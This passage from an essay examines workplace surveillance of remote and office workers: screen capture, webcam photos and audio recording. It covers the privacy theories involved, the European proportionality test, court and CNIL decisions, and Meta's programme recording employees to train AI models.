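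Employers could avoid collecting much of this. *Behavior Latticing* ran text recognition on each participant's own computer and never saved images that contained keywords linked to finance or healthcare. Participants could also pause the recording and delete images before the analysis. A keyword filter might still miss a message such as "it's back, call me". Microsoft's Recall, which takes a screenshot every few seconds to let users search their past activity, did not filter sensitive content at first. According to *PerceptFence* (2026), Microsoft added some filtering after heavy public criticism.

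The employer's three premises don't cover a child who walks behind a home worker during a webcam photograph, because the child works for nobody, receives no pay and has read no policy. The employer could suggest that the parent work in another room, but some homes have no spare room. An employer that insists on the photographs can't really suggest covering the lens between meetings, since that would defeat their purpose.

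Suppose a woman in an office quietly tells a friend that she is leaving her husband, and a colleague's AI notetaker picks it up from the next desk. Macnish distinguishes a passer-by who can't help overhearing a conversation through an open window from a spy who aims a laser microphone at a closed one. Both reduce the speakers' privacy, but only the spy violates it. The colleague falls in between, because he had no interest in this conversation but chose a device that records every conversation nearby. A person who overheard it could also keep quiet, whereas the notetaker may include the details in a summary.

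It is less obvious whether anyone loses privacy if only software reads a recording. In a 2005 argument about government surveillance, quoted by TeachPrivacy, the American judge Richard Posner said that machines cannot as such invade privacy by collecting and processing data, because "a computer is not a sentient being". Chopra and White reply in *Privacy and Artificial Agents, or, Is Google Reading My Email?* that it is irrelevant whether only software had access. They consider instead what the software can do with the information and what its owner has empowered it to do. They add that the law may treat a company as knowing what its software has learned.

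Chopra and White's view fits monitoring software better. An employer learns almost nothing about a worker when a program checks a screenshot for malware and then deletes the image. But if the program adds the note "probably looking for another job" beside the worker's name, a manager who reads it learns something private without opening the screenshot. Even someone who holds the access account of privacy should count that as a loss.

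Some recordings are kept without anyone learning their contents, directly or through software. Macnish imagines leaving his diary in a café and returning half an hour later to find it in a stranger's hands. If she has not opened it, he thinks he has lost control of it but no privacy. He may still be harmed, because she could pretend to have read it and blackmail him, and the threat would frighten him just as much. He used to decide whether to take risks with the diary and live with the results, but now she decides and could profit at his expense. An employer with an unopened archive of screen recordings is in a similar position to the stranger, and a manager could frighten a worker by mentioning it. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt (2020), in *Too Much Info*, think that data surveillance gives some reason to prefer the control account. The choice between the accounts matters less to the worker than it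 may seem, because Macnish agrees that losing control is harmful and may be worse than losing privacy.

Finally, an employer can point out that a supervisor walking past could have seen the same screen. Nissenbaum answers a similar argument about cameras in public places by saying that people can see a passer-by who looks at them, but not who is watching through a camera. She also denies that ten people glancing at your shopping trolley on different occasions is equivalent to one party recording it every time. A supervisor who walked past six times a day would catch six glimpses of a screen and forget most of them, while software that took a screenshot every five minutes would store 96 images in an eight-hour day.

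The employer's best reply is that recording is fairer than supervision in person. A supervisor sees the workers near the door most, and a worker who hears footsteps can hide what is on the screen. Software can sample everyone equally. This is a reasonable argument for random checks, but it does not justify keeping the pictures once someone has checked them.

### What employees judge acceptable

In *Good Intentions, Bad Inventions*, Constantinides and Quercia (2022) asked 131 American crowd-workers to judge 16 technologies for tracking productivity, each in an office and in remote work. Participants rated how hard each technology was to adopt, how intrusive it was and how harmful it was, and chose words such as "fair" or "unjust" to describe it. Their judgements followed three criteria, which the study lists in increasing order of importance: whether existing tools could do the job, whether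 the technology suited its purpose without getting in the way of work, and whether it avoided harming people or infringing their rights.

| What the technology tracked | Participants' judgement |
|---|---|
| Completed tasks | Morally right, but intrusive |
| Work emails | Morally right, and less harmful in remote work |
| Audio of meetings | Morally right by the words they chose, but harmful |
| Social media use in remote work | Intrusive and harmful |
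| Facial expressions | Technically easy, but harmful and morally wrong |
| Physical movements | Hard to adopt, intrusive, harmful and morally wrong |

Participants most clearly rejected tracking of the body and face. They considered recording meeting audio harmful because it captured what people said as well as the fact that they had met. They also judged tracking faces and eye movements outside meetings more harmful in remote work, which often takes place at home. This fits contextual integrity well, since the same technology was judged differently in a different setting.

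The study is more relevant to webcam photography than to screen capture, because its 16 technologies included a camera that records and analyses an employee's face outside meetings, but not screenshots. The sample was also unusual, since 54% were managers. The results are not entirely consistent, because Constantinides and Quercia describe physical tracking as both intrusive and harmful, but their table of overlaps shows no technology that was both.

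More recent surveys suggest that people accept some recording if they trust the limits on it. *AutoMeet* (2025) asked staff in automotive engineering whether they would agree to have meetings recorded to produce minutes if the recording was then deleted and never used for anything else. On a scale from 1 (yes) to 4 (no), the 41 answers averaged 1.59. The most common reason against recording, given by 12 people, was the protection of personal or confidential information. Four feared misuse beyond the original purpose, although the question ruled this out. Because the question also specified deletion, the result can't show that staff would accept an archive.

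*REMORA* (2026) surveyed 50 people about an assistant that listens to conversations and helps its user remember them. Of these, 92% were at least slightly concerned about privacy, but 64% answered "yes" or "maybe" to using one that worked by consent. The paper concludes that people worry more about control over the record than about the recording itself. But the respondents were considering a device for their own benefit, and might feel differently about one that benefited their employer. *Black Mirror?* (2026) examined online comments about a wearable recorder and found that people also worried about AI inferring their intentions and turning everyday moments into possible evidence.

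### What each form of recording takes

Screen capture records a person's unfinished thinking, such as a question they looked up because they were embarrassed to ask it. Workers can protect some of this by moving private business to their phones. That doesn't protect them from webcam photographs, which show what they look like and, at home, something of how they live.

Audio recording captures the words of anyone the employee talks to, such as a customer, a plumber or a child's teacher on the phone. *Evaluating Memory Capability in Continuous Lifelog Scenario* (2026) points out that microphones left on all day inevitably record colleagues, family and strangers who have not consented. A webcam photographs only what is in front of the lens, but a microphone can pick up people around a corner or through an open door who have no idea it is there.

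An employer could use a voiceprint to keep only its employee's speech, but the software would still have to process everyone else's voices to decide which ones to discard. The employee's words alone can also reveal private information about other people. For example, a transcript containing only "I'm so sorry, when did your mother get the diagnosis?" would still record the mother's illness.

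## When monitoring is proportionate

Under European law, an employer that records something private has to show that the monitoring is proportionate. The monitoring must help achieve a legitimate aim, go no further than the aim requires, and not harm workers more than the aim justifies. The requirement comes from both the GDPR and Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. National courts must apply Article 8 even when the employer is a private company.

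### The test, question by question

Courts and regulators word the test differently, but they ask much the same questions:

1. Is the employer's aim legitimate?
2. Does the monitoring serve that aim?
3. Would something milder serve it about as well?
4. Is the aim worth the cost to workers that remains?
5. Did the employer tell workers clearly and in advance?
6. Are there safeguards against misuse?

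Asking the questions in this order saves work, because a scheme that fails an early one needs no further weighing. The law firm Lewis Silkin describes an example from the guidance of the British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, in which an employer gives senior managers access to automatic webcam images to check whether remote staff are at work. The aim is legitimate and the images would serve it, but the employer could instead check log-on times and ask staff about any discrepancies. The regulator therefore considers the webcam images disproportionate.

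European regulators call this search for a milder measure "subsidiarity". The Article 29 Working Party's *Avis sur le traitement des données à caractère personnel* (2018), an opinion by the EU's data-protection authorities, lists subsidiarity beside proportionality and adds that employees should receive concrete information about the monitoring.

Monitoring is proportionate if the employer has good enough reasons for it, whether or not the worker freely consented. A bank may film its counters over a cashier's objection if the risk of robbery justifies it. A signed consent form does not make it lawful to film an accountant all day, because the GDPR's data minimisation rule, which applies under every legal basis, forbids collecting more data than the purpose needs.

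### Bărbulescu v. Romania

The leading human-rights case concerns Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian sales engineer who opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company banned personal use of its computers. In July 2007 it monitored his messages for nine days, then confronted him with a 45-page transcript that included intimate messages to his fiancée, and dismissed him. The Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

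In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights held, by eleven votes to six, that those courts had not properly protected his private life. It gave national courts six factors to consider:

- **Notice.** Did the employer tell the worker beforehand that it might monitor, and how?
- **Extent.** Did it record only the flow of messages or also their content, how many of them, for how long, and how many people saw the results?
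- **Reasons.** Did it have legitimate reasons? Reading content requires weightier ones.
- **Alternatives.** Could it have reached its aim without reading the messages in full?
- **Consequences.** What happened to the worker, and did the employer use the results for the aim it had declared?
- **Safeguards.** In particular, was the employer unable to read the content unless it had warned the worker in advance?

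Bărbulescu knew that personal use was banned, but the Romanian courts had not established whether he knew that the company might read his messages. A ban on private chat does not tell employees that they may be monitored. The Court added that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero".

An employer needs a stronger justification for capturing screens or transcribing audio than for logging hours, because the resulting files let it read what employees write and say. This applies even if nobody has opened the files yet.

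### The French property company

The clearest application of the test to screen capture is a French decision of 19 December 2024, in which the data-protection regulator, the Commission Nationale de l'Informatique et des Libertés (CNIL), fined a small property company €40,000. Botchorichvili, in *France*, identifies the company's software as Time Doctor, the commercial time tracker described earlier.

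According to Arthur Cox (2025), an Irish law firm, the software ran on some employees' computers from September 2021 to October 2022 to track hours and productivity during remote work. It counted employees as inactive if they didn't use the keyboard or mouse for a set period, which Lewis Silkin puts at between 3 and 15 minutes. The company could deduct pay for inactive time unless the employee justified it or made up the time. A letting agent who spent forty minutes on the phone to a landlord without touching the computer would have had to explain the call or risk losing pay for it.

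The CNIL found that this did not reliably count working hours, the software's stated purpose, and that the intrusion was excessive. Hogan Lovells' *Overview of the CNIL's enforcement actions in 2024* (2025) explains that employees could not reasonably expect permanent automated surveillance, and the company had shown no exceptional circumstances to justify it. The company therefore could not rely on legitimate interests and had no legal basis for the monitoring.

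The software measured productivity by comparing time on websites and programs with total working time, using the company's own labels for what was productive. It also took screenshots at intervals that management set for each employee. Lewis Silkin gives a range of 3 to 15 minutes, or 32 to 160 images in an eight-hour day. The CNIL objected that screenshots can capture sensitive personal information and that there are less intrusive ways to assess productivity. This part of the monitoring had no legal basis either.

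Two cameras on the company's premises continuously recorded pictures and sound in a work area and a break area, and supervisors could watch live on a phone app. The company said the cameras were meant to prevent theft, which is a legitimate aim. The CNIL said that permanent filming of employees requires exceptional circumstances and that workplace cameras should not, in principle, record sound. It found that the recording broke the data minimisation rule. A camera on the entrance would also have deterred thieves, without recording employees' conversations in the break area.

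The remaining breaches concerned information and safeguards. The company had put a "video-monitored space" sign on one door and told staff about the software orally, but neither its contracts nor its internal documents explained the monitoring properly. Several people shared one administrator account, so nobody could tell who had looked at an employee's data. The company had also failed to write an impact assessment for the software.

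The company argued that the measures had lasted only eleven weeks, a shorter period than Arthur Cox gives. Mooney, in *GDPR*, reports that the company also said it had told employees how the software worked and that they could enter their hours by hand instead without adverse consequences. The short duration is a reason for a smaller fine, but it does not give the software a legal basis. The offer of manual entry weakens the case for the software because it shows that the company already had a less intrusive way to record hours.

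The CNIL considered the company's size and finances when setting the fine. It did not name the company, partly because the company had withdrawn the software immediately during the inspection, according to TechGDPR's *Data protection digest 1-15 Feb 2025* (2025). Botchorichvili writes that the CNIL still published the decision because the breaches were serious and it wanted to inform other employees who might face such monitoring.

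The CNIL's *Tables Informatique & Libertés* (2025), a digest of decisions and case law, summarises an unpublished order of November 2023 about remote workers. In that order, the regulator treated constant video, permanent screen sharing, keystroke logging and regular screenshots as disproportionate, except in rare cases where the nature of the task justifies them.

### Hidden cameras at Samaritaine

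Samaritaine, a Paris department store, had a better reason to record because thefts from its stockrooms had increased. In August 2023 it installed cameras there that looked like smoke detectors and could record sound. Employees discovered them within weeks. The German data-protection blog datenschutz notizen reports that there were five cameras and that the employees dismantled them and took the memory cards. On 18 September 2025 the CNIL fined the store €100,000.

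The CNIL's *Hidden cameras* (2025) accepts that an employer may hide cameras temporarily, in exceptional circumstances, after a documented analysis. Samaritaine had reported thefts, and the cameras' technical features seemed to confirm that it meant to use them only temporarily. But it had not documented an analysis beforehand, had left the cameras out of its impact assessment, and had not told its data protection officer, who advises on GDPR compliance, until several weeks after installing them. The microphones were a separate breach because they had recorded personal conversations between employees.

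The European Court of Human Rights accepted secret filming of employees in *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019). A Spanish supermarket had found large differences between its stock and its sales, so the manager hid cameras above the tills for ten days. They filmed staff helping people to take goods without paying, and the supermarket dismissed the workers involved. Although nobody had told the workers about the hidden cameras, the Court found no violation of their right to private life because the suspicion was serious, the cameras covered an area open to customers, few people watched the footage, and the filming stopped once the manager had identified those responsible.

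Samaritaine would have had to address these points before it bought the cameras if it had carried out an impact assessment. Under the GDPR, the employer must describe what it plans to collect and why, explain why the collection is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to people, and set out measures to reduce them. If a high risk would remain, it must consult the regulator before starting. The assessment can easily become a formality because the employer is assessing its own plan. But the employer has to commit in writing to an aim and a reason for rejecting milder measures, which a court can later compare with what happened.

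### A webcam on all day

In 2022 a Dutch court considered an employer's order to keep a webcam on. Chetu, a Florida software company, had told a remote employee in the Netherlands to spend the whole working day logged into a "virtual classroom" with his screen shared and his camera on. He refused to switch on the camera, saying that he was uncomfortable being watched for nine hours a day and that Chetu could already see his screen. The company dismissed him within days for refusing to work.

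The court ruled the dismissal invalid and awarded him about €75,000, including €50,000 for unfair dismissal. It relied on Article 8 and on earlier human-rights decisions that treat video surveillance at work as a considerable intrusion. The privacy argument succeeded in an ordinary employment dispute, so the worker did not have to wait for a regulator.

Webcam photographs taken every three minutes are less continuous than Chetu's video, but they leave an archive, which live video need not do, so an employer cannot assume that a court would treat them more leniently. Even in video meetings, French employers generally cannot require people to keep their cameras on throughout, according to the government website Service-Public.fr. Exceptions include personnel interviews and meetings with outside clients.

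### Recent decisions and the monitoring they allow

Most published decisions of the last two years went against employers, which is unsurprising because people complain about monitoring that seems excessive. The CNIL's *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026) reports that the regulator sanctioned 16 organisations in 2025 over video surveillance of employees, out of 83 sanctions. The fines ranged from €5,000 to €100,000, according to L&E Global's *France* (2026). These cases concern workplace cameras, so they show little about how often employers break the rules on screen capture.

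A judgment of 18 March 2026 from France's highest civil court, the Court of Cassation, is more favourable to monitoring. The lawyer Chhum explains that an employer may use location tracking to check the hours of mobile workers if they have very limited autonomy and no reliable alternative exists. He warns against extending this to sales representatives, who have more freedom to organise their day. A location record may closely match the working day of someone on a fixed round, but it might not show that a sales representative in a café is preparing a pitch.

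Regulators have also accepted detailed monitoring of some tasks. In December 2023 the CNIL fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million, but it recognised that large volumes and short delivery times could make it necessary to track parcels and workstations in real time. It objected to particular measurements, such as one that flagged an item if the worker had stored it less than 1.25 seconds after the previous action. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, Amazon reasoned that such speed suggested a safety risk or an inventory error. The CNIL accepted the aim of preventing errors but considered this constant measurement too intrusive.

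An employer can keep the benefit of recording phone calls while collecting much less. Cosmospace, a French company that sells clairvoyance by phone, recorded every conversation in full for training and quality control, and to prove that customers had agreed to a contract. According to Hogan Lovells, the CNIL decided that occasional, random recordings were enough for training. To prove a contract, the company could record only the part of the call in which the customer agreed, and only if it had no other proof, such as written confirmation.

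### Measuring output at the forty-person firm

The firm described earlier captures the screens of its 40 remote workers every 30 seconds, photographs each worker by webcam every three minutes, and records audio all day. If it wants to measure output, that aim is legitimate.

The firm has difficulty with the second question because, as explained earlier, visible activity is often a poor guide to output. Screenshots at least show some of the work itself, which webcam photographs do not.

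The firm could easily find milder measures, such as counting finished invoices, reviewing completed work, or holding a weekly conversation about what went well. A manager who cannot judge a finished design will not judge it better from 960 pictures of the designer's screen, so the firm would have a weak argument that it needs screenshots for jobs with no simple count.

Suppose the firm has a more specific question, such as how much of the team's time goes into copying figures between two systems. It could answer this with very few screenshots. If the true share is *p* and the firm takes *n* screenshots at random moments, the estimate will be within about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of the truth 19 times in 20. For a share of 30% and a margin of five percentage points, *n* is about 320, or eight screenshots per worker over a month, whereas the firm's plan collects 38,400 from the team every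 day.

Those eight screenshots are far too few to judge or rank individual workers fairly, which is an advantage for a firm that only wants to improve its systems. The screenshots would still need redaction.

The original plan therefore fails the third question, and possibly the second. Telling workers about it clearly would satisfy the fifth, but would not fix those failures.

### Investigating a suspected theft

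Employers have a stronger case for recording when they need to protect data. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* argues that surveillance should target "insider threats", people with authorised access whose actions may harm the organisation. It cites a figure from DTEX, a company that sells software to counter such threats, that 15% of departing employees stole sensitive intellectual property. Even if that figure is too high, a stolen customer list can ruin a small business.

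The best argument for recording everyone is that an employer can't know in advance who will steal data, and a theft may be over before anyone suspects it. But screen capture is rarely the only record. Logs of downloads, file access and USB connections can preserve the important steps without exposing private messages, and the employer can prevent some thefts by limiting who may export data.

Recording everything can also make security worse. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* warns that excessive alerts may obscure meaningful signs of a threat. It also says that people who cause harm unintentionally are the largest group of insider threats, and that human error accounts for 80% of their actions. Training and a block on sending customer files to outside addresses would help more with these mistakes than an archive of screenshots would.

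Suppose the firm finds from its logs that one employee downloaded the whole client list late on a Sunday, a week before leaving for a competitor. The firm should first check whether the download had an ordinary explanation, such as a scheduled report. If it still has good grounds for suspicion and can't resolve the matter from the logs, it could capture that employee's screen for ten working days while the client database is open. At one hour of use a day and one screenshot every 30 seconds, it would collect 1,200 images. Under the original plan, it would collect 384,000 images from the whole team over the same period, nearly all showing the screens of people nobody suspects.

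This narrower measure has a fair chance of passing the test. The firm should write down the suspicion, the end date and why logs were not enough, and its general policy should already have told staff that it may investigate in this way. To keep this investigation secret, it needs a justification like the Spanish supermarket's. The photographs and audio recordings should stop, because a picture of the suspect's face does not help show where the client list went.

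The firm must also keep to the limits once the search begins. TechGDPR describes a Danish case in which a company investigating a former employee's work computer during a dispute came across a private email account by accident. It kept searching and downloaded emails after realising the account was private, and the Danish regulator criticised it. Someone investigating the client list who comes across a message about a divorce is likewise not entitled to keep reading just because the investigation began lawfully.

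### How the settings change the answer

| Setting | Broad version | Narrow version | What the narrow version changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | Every 30 seconds | A few random moments a month | Workers are no longer under near-constant surveillance |
| Duration | Permanent | Ten working days | The recording ends with the investigation |
| Redaction | None | Software removes private windows before upload | Fewer messages from relatives and clients reach the employer |
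| Retention | Every image for a year | Deletion after review | Managers cannot search old images for new faults |
| Access | A login that all managers share | Two named people, with a log of what they open | The firm can trace misuse |

Narrowing what monitoring captures can make it less useful. If an employee suspected of leaking a client list sent it through private webmail, redaction might hide the only evidence. The firm could keep private windows blacked out unless the logs record a customer file leaving through one of them, and then let one named person view only the captures from that moment.

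The CNIL considered it disproportionate for Amazon to flag every period of inactivity over ten minutes, because workers would in practice have to be ready to justify each one. After the fine, Amazon raised the limit to 30 minutes and switched off the 1.25-second measurement, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Employee Monitoring* (2024). A longer limit lets workers go to the toilet or talk to a colleague without accounting for it.

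Retention also mattered. Amazon kept all the raw scanner data and the associated measurements for 31 days. The CNIL thought the company could assess workers without keeping such detailed records, for example by using weekly statistics on each worker.

None of these settings can justify monitoring that does not serve its aim. One webcam photograph a day, deleted after an hour, is much less intrusive than 160, but the employer still learns almost nothing about output from it.

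### Is balancing too uncertain and too late?

Critics object that nobody can know beforehand how a court will weigh all these factors, and the two leading human-rights cases support this objection. In *Bărbulescu*, a first panel of the European Court of Human Rights found no violation by six votes to one, but the Grand Chamber, its larger panel, reversed the decision. In *López Ribalda*, the first panel found a violation, also by six to one, and the Grand Chamber again reversed the decision. A personnel manager can hardly be sure of the answer when experienced judges disagree this much after years of argument.

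Earlier decisions are also hard to learn from because few are published. Hogan Lovells notes that the CNIL published only 12 of its 87 sanction decisions in 2024, which makes its position harder to understand. In 2025 it published 10 of 83. The CNIL's digest of unpublished decisions helps, but a worker is unlikely to consult it before accepting a job.

Delay may be a worse problem for workers. Ius Laboris' *France* (2019) describes a translation firm with nine employees, some of whom complained to the CNIL between 2013 and 2017 about being filmed at their desks. The regulator alerted the firm to the rules twice, and fined it €20,000 only in 2019. The property company was fined more than two years after it stopped using the software. French fines also go to the state, so a worker who lost pay because of a false "inactive" flag gets nothing from the fine.

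A fixed ban would be clearer, but it would be difficult to write one for such different jobs. Workers could recognise a breach without a lawyer, and employers would know what not to buy. But European financial rules require investment firms to record calls about clients' orders, while recording every call in a personnel department would be outrageous. A rule against continuous screen recording might suit most offices but prevent a bank from recording the screens of the few computers that can release very large payments.

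The CNIL takes a middle position, presuming that some practices are unlawful unless the employer proves an exception. Its June 2025 answers to French road hauliers, published by their federation, FNTR (2025), illustrate this. The hauliers had asked about its guidance on AI cameras in lorry cabs, under which such systems may not continuously monitor drivers during working time. Employers may depart from a CNIL recommendation, but they must justify doing so with objective, verifiable circumstances.

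A presumption against regular screenshots seems better than either a general ban or a fresh weighing in every case, because most employers would know not to start and the bank could still be an exception. Where hardly any job could justify a practice, as with all-day webcam monitoring to check attendance, a complete ban would rule out few justified uses and save workers from having to argue. It would also help the employers who are most likely to get the balance wrong. The CNIL told Service-Public.fr that complaints about this kind of abuse concern small companies without a legal department or data protection officer, and such firms can follow a plain prohibition much more easily than a six-part test.

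## When recordings are reused, shared or leaked

The proportionality test measures a recording against the employer's stated aim, but once the recording exists, people can use it for other things. A firm that captures an employee's screen to investigate a stolen client list also gets a record of how he does his job, whom he chats to and how often he looks at flats for sale.

Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, an employer can reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the original one only if the person consents or a law allows it. The original purpose must also be specific, so "improving the business" would be too vague.

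An employer may find a new use for its recordings, as when a manager searches security footage for people who arrive late. A third party may also receive them, usually from the employer or its software vendor. Recordings can also leak by accident, for instance when somebody saves them in a folder with the wrong permissions. Purpose limitation restricts deliberate use and sharing, but protection against accidents depends on security and on how much the employer has kept.

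### New uses for old recordings

Employers can reuse screen recordings for purposes that nobody had in mind when the recording began. A month of recordings shows how many invoices a clerk finished, but the employer can also go back to it later to settle a complaint, train a new clerk, or find out who was looking for another job or has been in touch with a union. A simple count of finished invoices has narrower uses, such as calculating bonuses or planning staffing. Each new use of the recordings takes little work because the files already exist and AI can search them.

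Employers can also inspect employees' work through software that wasn't meant for monitoring. Bussewitz (2026), in *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you*, describes the case of Arianna Anaya, who taught a college writing class. Her students uploaded essays to teaching software, often about abuse, eating disorders or family trauma, and she commented on them there. She discovered that an administrator was reading both the essays and her comments. A colleague then printed out her comments, criticised their casual tone and accused her of departing from the syllabus. A few months later, the college did not renew her contract. She doesn't know exactly why, and the comments may have had nothing to do with it.

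Reuse can also help workers. If an employer disputes a worker's overtime, she could use old screenshots to show that she was still working at nine in the evening.

The GDPR lists five things an employer should consider when deciding whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one. Suppose a firm has collected screenshots to catch data theft:

| Consideration | Reuse to trace a customer file sent to the wrong address | Reuse to train an AI agent |
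|---|---|---|
| Link with the original purpose | Close, since both protect company data | Weak |
| Context, including the relationship with the worker | Staff knew about security checks | Staff had no reason to expect it |
| Nature of the data | A few screenshots, perhaps with a private message | Everyone's screenshots, almost certainly with many private messages |
| Possible consequences | Discipline for one person | Automation of part of many people's jobs |
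| Safeguards | Two named people look, then delete | Redaction before training, since removing data from a trained model is difficult |

Tracing the file would probably be compatible, but training the agent probably would not. The firm might call the training "scientific research", which the GDPR treats as compatible in principle if there are proper safeguards, but the firm would have to show that developing its own product counts as research.

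If an employer names AI training as the purpose of recording from the start, it doesn't have to show that the training is compatible with an earlier purpose. It would still need a legal basis, and the recording would still have to be proportionate.

### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

Meta told staff on 21 April 2026 that the purpose of its Model Capability Initiative (MCI) was to train AI. Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), which carries Reuters' account of the internal memos, says the software would record the mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes of employees in the United States and take occasional snapshots of their screens. Meta wanted the data because its models performed poorly at things people do easily on a computer, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. Employees could help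 "simply by doing their daily work", according to one memo.

The day before, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had described a future in which AI agents "primarily do the work" while people direct and review them. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the company would use the recordings only to train models, not to assess performance. He also said there were safeguards for "sensitive content" but did not explain what Meta would exclude.

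The software recorded people's activity across hundreds of websites, including Google, LinkedIn and Slack, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Because the list included Gmail, employees asked what would happen to their health and financial information. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that Bosworth suggested not checking personal email on a work computer. Asked about opting out, he replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop." The programme excluded staff in Europe, which Platformer attributes to privacy law and worker protections there.

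By the end of May, more than 1,600 Meta employees had signed a petition against the company's employee-tracking programme, according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. They warned that collecting the data risked "breaches and unauthorized disclosure". An engineer wrote in a widely shared note that taking the contents of people's screens without their consent was an invasion of privacy and exploitation.

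On 2 June, Meta made concessions that let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and ask for an exemption, Paul (2026) reported in *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns*. Meta had also reduced the drain on laptop batteries, after complaints that included a jump in home internet use. An employee could pause the recording before booking a doctor's appointment, but not before a relative's message appeared on the screen without warning. The employees behind the petition still wanted Meta to scrap the programme "entirely, immediately, forever".

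On 22 June, an engineer reported in an internal security notice that anyone at Meta could open data from the programme. The notice covered 45,000 database tables, which WIRED said included "private conversations, people and performance data". One employee said the tables also contained people's tax and medical records (Quartz, 2026). Meta rated the incident 2 on a scale from 0 to 5, where 0 is the most severe. It said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data, and paused the programme while it investigated.

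In an interview filmed in late June, Bosworth said a researcher had moved the data to the wrong place and there had been no outside intrusion, according to The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*. That makes the incident less serious than a theft by hackers, but colleagues are often the people workers least want reading their medical records or complaints about a manager.

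In April, Bosworth had assured staff that the programme had passed a privacy review. After the exposure, he told them that Meta had not run the programme to the standards in that review. Quartz also mentions earlier reports that the software collected more data than Meta had told employees and that Meta did not encrypt the data.

The performance data in the exposed tables shows that the recordings contained material for assessing employees, so employees depended entirely on Meta to keep its promise not to use the recordings for this. The data does not prove that Meta broke its promise, because the software could have captured it while a manager was writing an appraisal.

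The programme was still suspended in mid-September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). By then the petition had more than 1,800 signatures. Meta had not cancelled the programme, but indicated that participation would be optional if it resumed. The company had not said whether it used the recordings to train any model, and Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026), from late October, found that the published accounts of this contradicted each other.

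Other companies have similar reasons to want such data. In 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI. According to Platformer, Scale built its business on collecting data about how contractors do tasks. In 2024, Alexandr Wang, then Scale's chief executive, said that no pool of valuable data for training agents was "just sitting around anywhere". An employer with thousands of people at computers has something close to such a pool. Platformer expects others to follow Meta, partly because AI developers have already used most of the easily available human writing.

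### Who should benefit from recorded skill?

Meta treated the recordings as part of the job its employees were already doing. An employer can defend this by pointing out that wages normally buy whatever the work produces. A programmer does not get a royalty when her code earns money, so it seems odd to owe her a royalty for a recording of her writing it.

Carolan (2026), in *Meta’s Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor*, argues that worker data has value apart from the work it describes. She cites law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa's term "captured capital" for data that firms collect from workers without their agreement or through coercion, in order to automate workplaces. Ajunwa argues that this practice displaces workers and strengthens the employer's control.

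Suppose an accountant earns $60 an hour, and her firm would otherwise pay a contractor $40 an hour to do similar tasks for an AI company to record. Her wage pays for her accounting work. Recording that work also saves the firm up to $40 an hour, minus the cost of recording, and the dispute is about who should get that saving. The employer could argue that she does no extra work for it, while she could argue that the contractor's fee shows the recording is worth money.

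I think timing matters a good deal here.

The accountant agreed to her salary when her accounts were the only product being discussed. If the firm later starts recording her and won't let her opt out, she can renegotiate only by threatening to leave. Someone who knows about the recording before taking the job can at least ask for more money, though a junior applicant may not get it.

Employees have always written manuals and trained their successors, usually without extra pay, and a defender of recording can also compare it with this work. But someone writing a manual chooses what to include and can leave out a clumsy habit or a private message. Each reader also has to learn from the manual individually, whereas a company can copy an agent trained on recordings as often as it likes and sell it to others, which Carolan says Meta hopes to do.

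Platformer compares the programme with Taylorism, in which managers timed factory workers with a stopwatch and broke their skilled work into simple motions, so that it could be done faster and by lower-paid workers. Employers were taking over workers' skills long before AI, which weakens the claim that Meta did something wholly new but doesn't show that the older practice was fair.

Meta's explanations support different conclusions about how much its employees contributed. If the models needed only to learn how a dropdown menu works, the employees contributed little, because that knowledge is common. But Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told a company meeting that "AI models learn from watching really smart people do things". According to WIRED, he added that Meta's employees were on average significantly more intelligent than the contractors it could hire to produce such data. If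 he is right, the recordings are valuable because of the people recorded, which strengthens the employees' case for a share of that value.

It is harder to say what an employer owes people who lose their jobs. Meta announced cuts of about 10% of its workforce in the same week as the recording programme, but the cuts began a month later, almost certainly too soon for agents trained on the recordings to have replaced anyone. Even if such agents eventually replace people, an employee could not save her job by refusing to be recorded, because the model could learn from her colleagues. The people replaced may also work for a different company that buys the agent, and may never have been recorded.

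Paying people for their recordings and helping people who lose their jobs are therefore separate obligations. A bonus for Meta's engineers would not help a payroll clerk elsewhere who lost their job. Severance pay and retraining would, and the reasons for offering them would be the same if the agent had learned from paid contractors.

Carolan compares Meta's employees with the writers and illustrators suing AI companies for using their work, but accepts that switching between tabs is not like writing a novel and that employment differs from copyright. Employees have the weaker legal claim because their employer usually owns what they make at work. Privacy law doesn't settle the matter either. Li Andersson, who chairs the European Parliament's employment committee, told Carolan that Meta was mainly interested in "pooling together the labor of workers", not in how any individual behaves. Even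 perfect redaction of private messages would not address this objection to the pooling of labor.

### What monitoring platforms send to other companies

Monitoring software can also send workers' data to other companies. In 2026, researchers from Northeastern University, Vanderbilt and the University of California, Berkeley examined nine platforms: Apploye, Buddy Punch, Deputy, Desklog, Hubstaff, Monitask, Time Doctor 2, VeriClock and When I Work. They signed up for each as an employer, set it up for workers, then logged in as an employee and captured what the websites and apps sent to other companies.

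All nine platforms shared identifying details, such as the worker's name, email address and company. The researchers recorded 121 instances, and the recipients included Facebook, Google, Microsoft and AppLovin, a mobile advertising company. The platforms also sent information about workers' online activity, such as web pages visited, IP addresses and device details, to 145 outside domains, including yandex.com, which belongs to a Russian technology company.

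Three of the nine apps could track a worker's precise location at any time, even when running in the background and potentially after the worker had clocked out. Employers could set three of the apps to require access to the phone's motion sensors before a worker could clock in.

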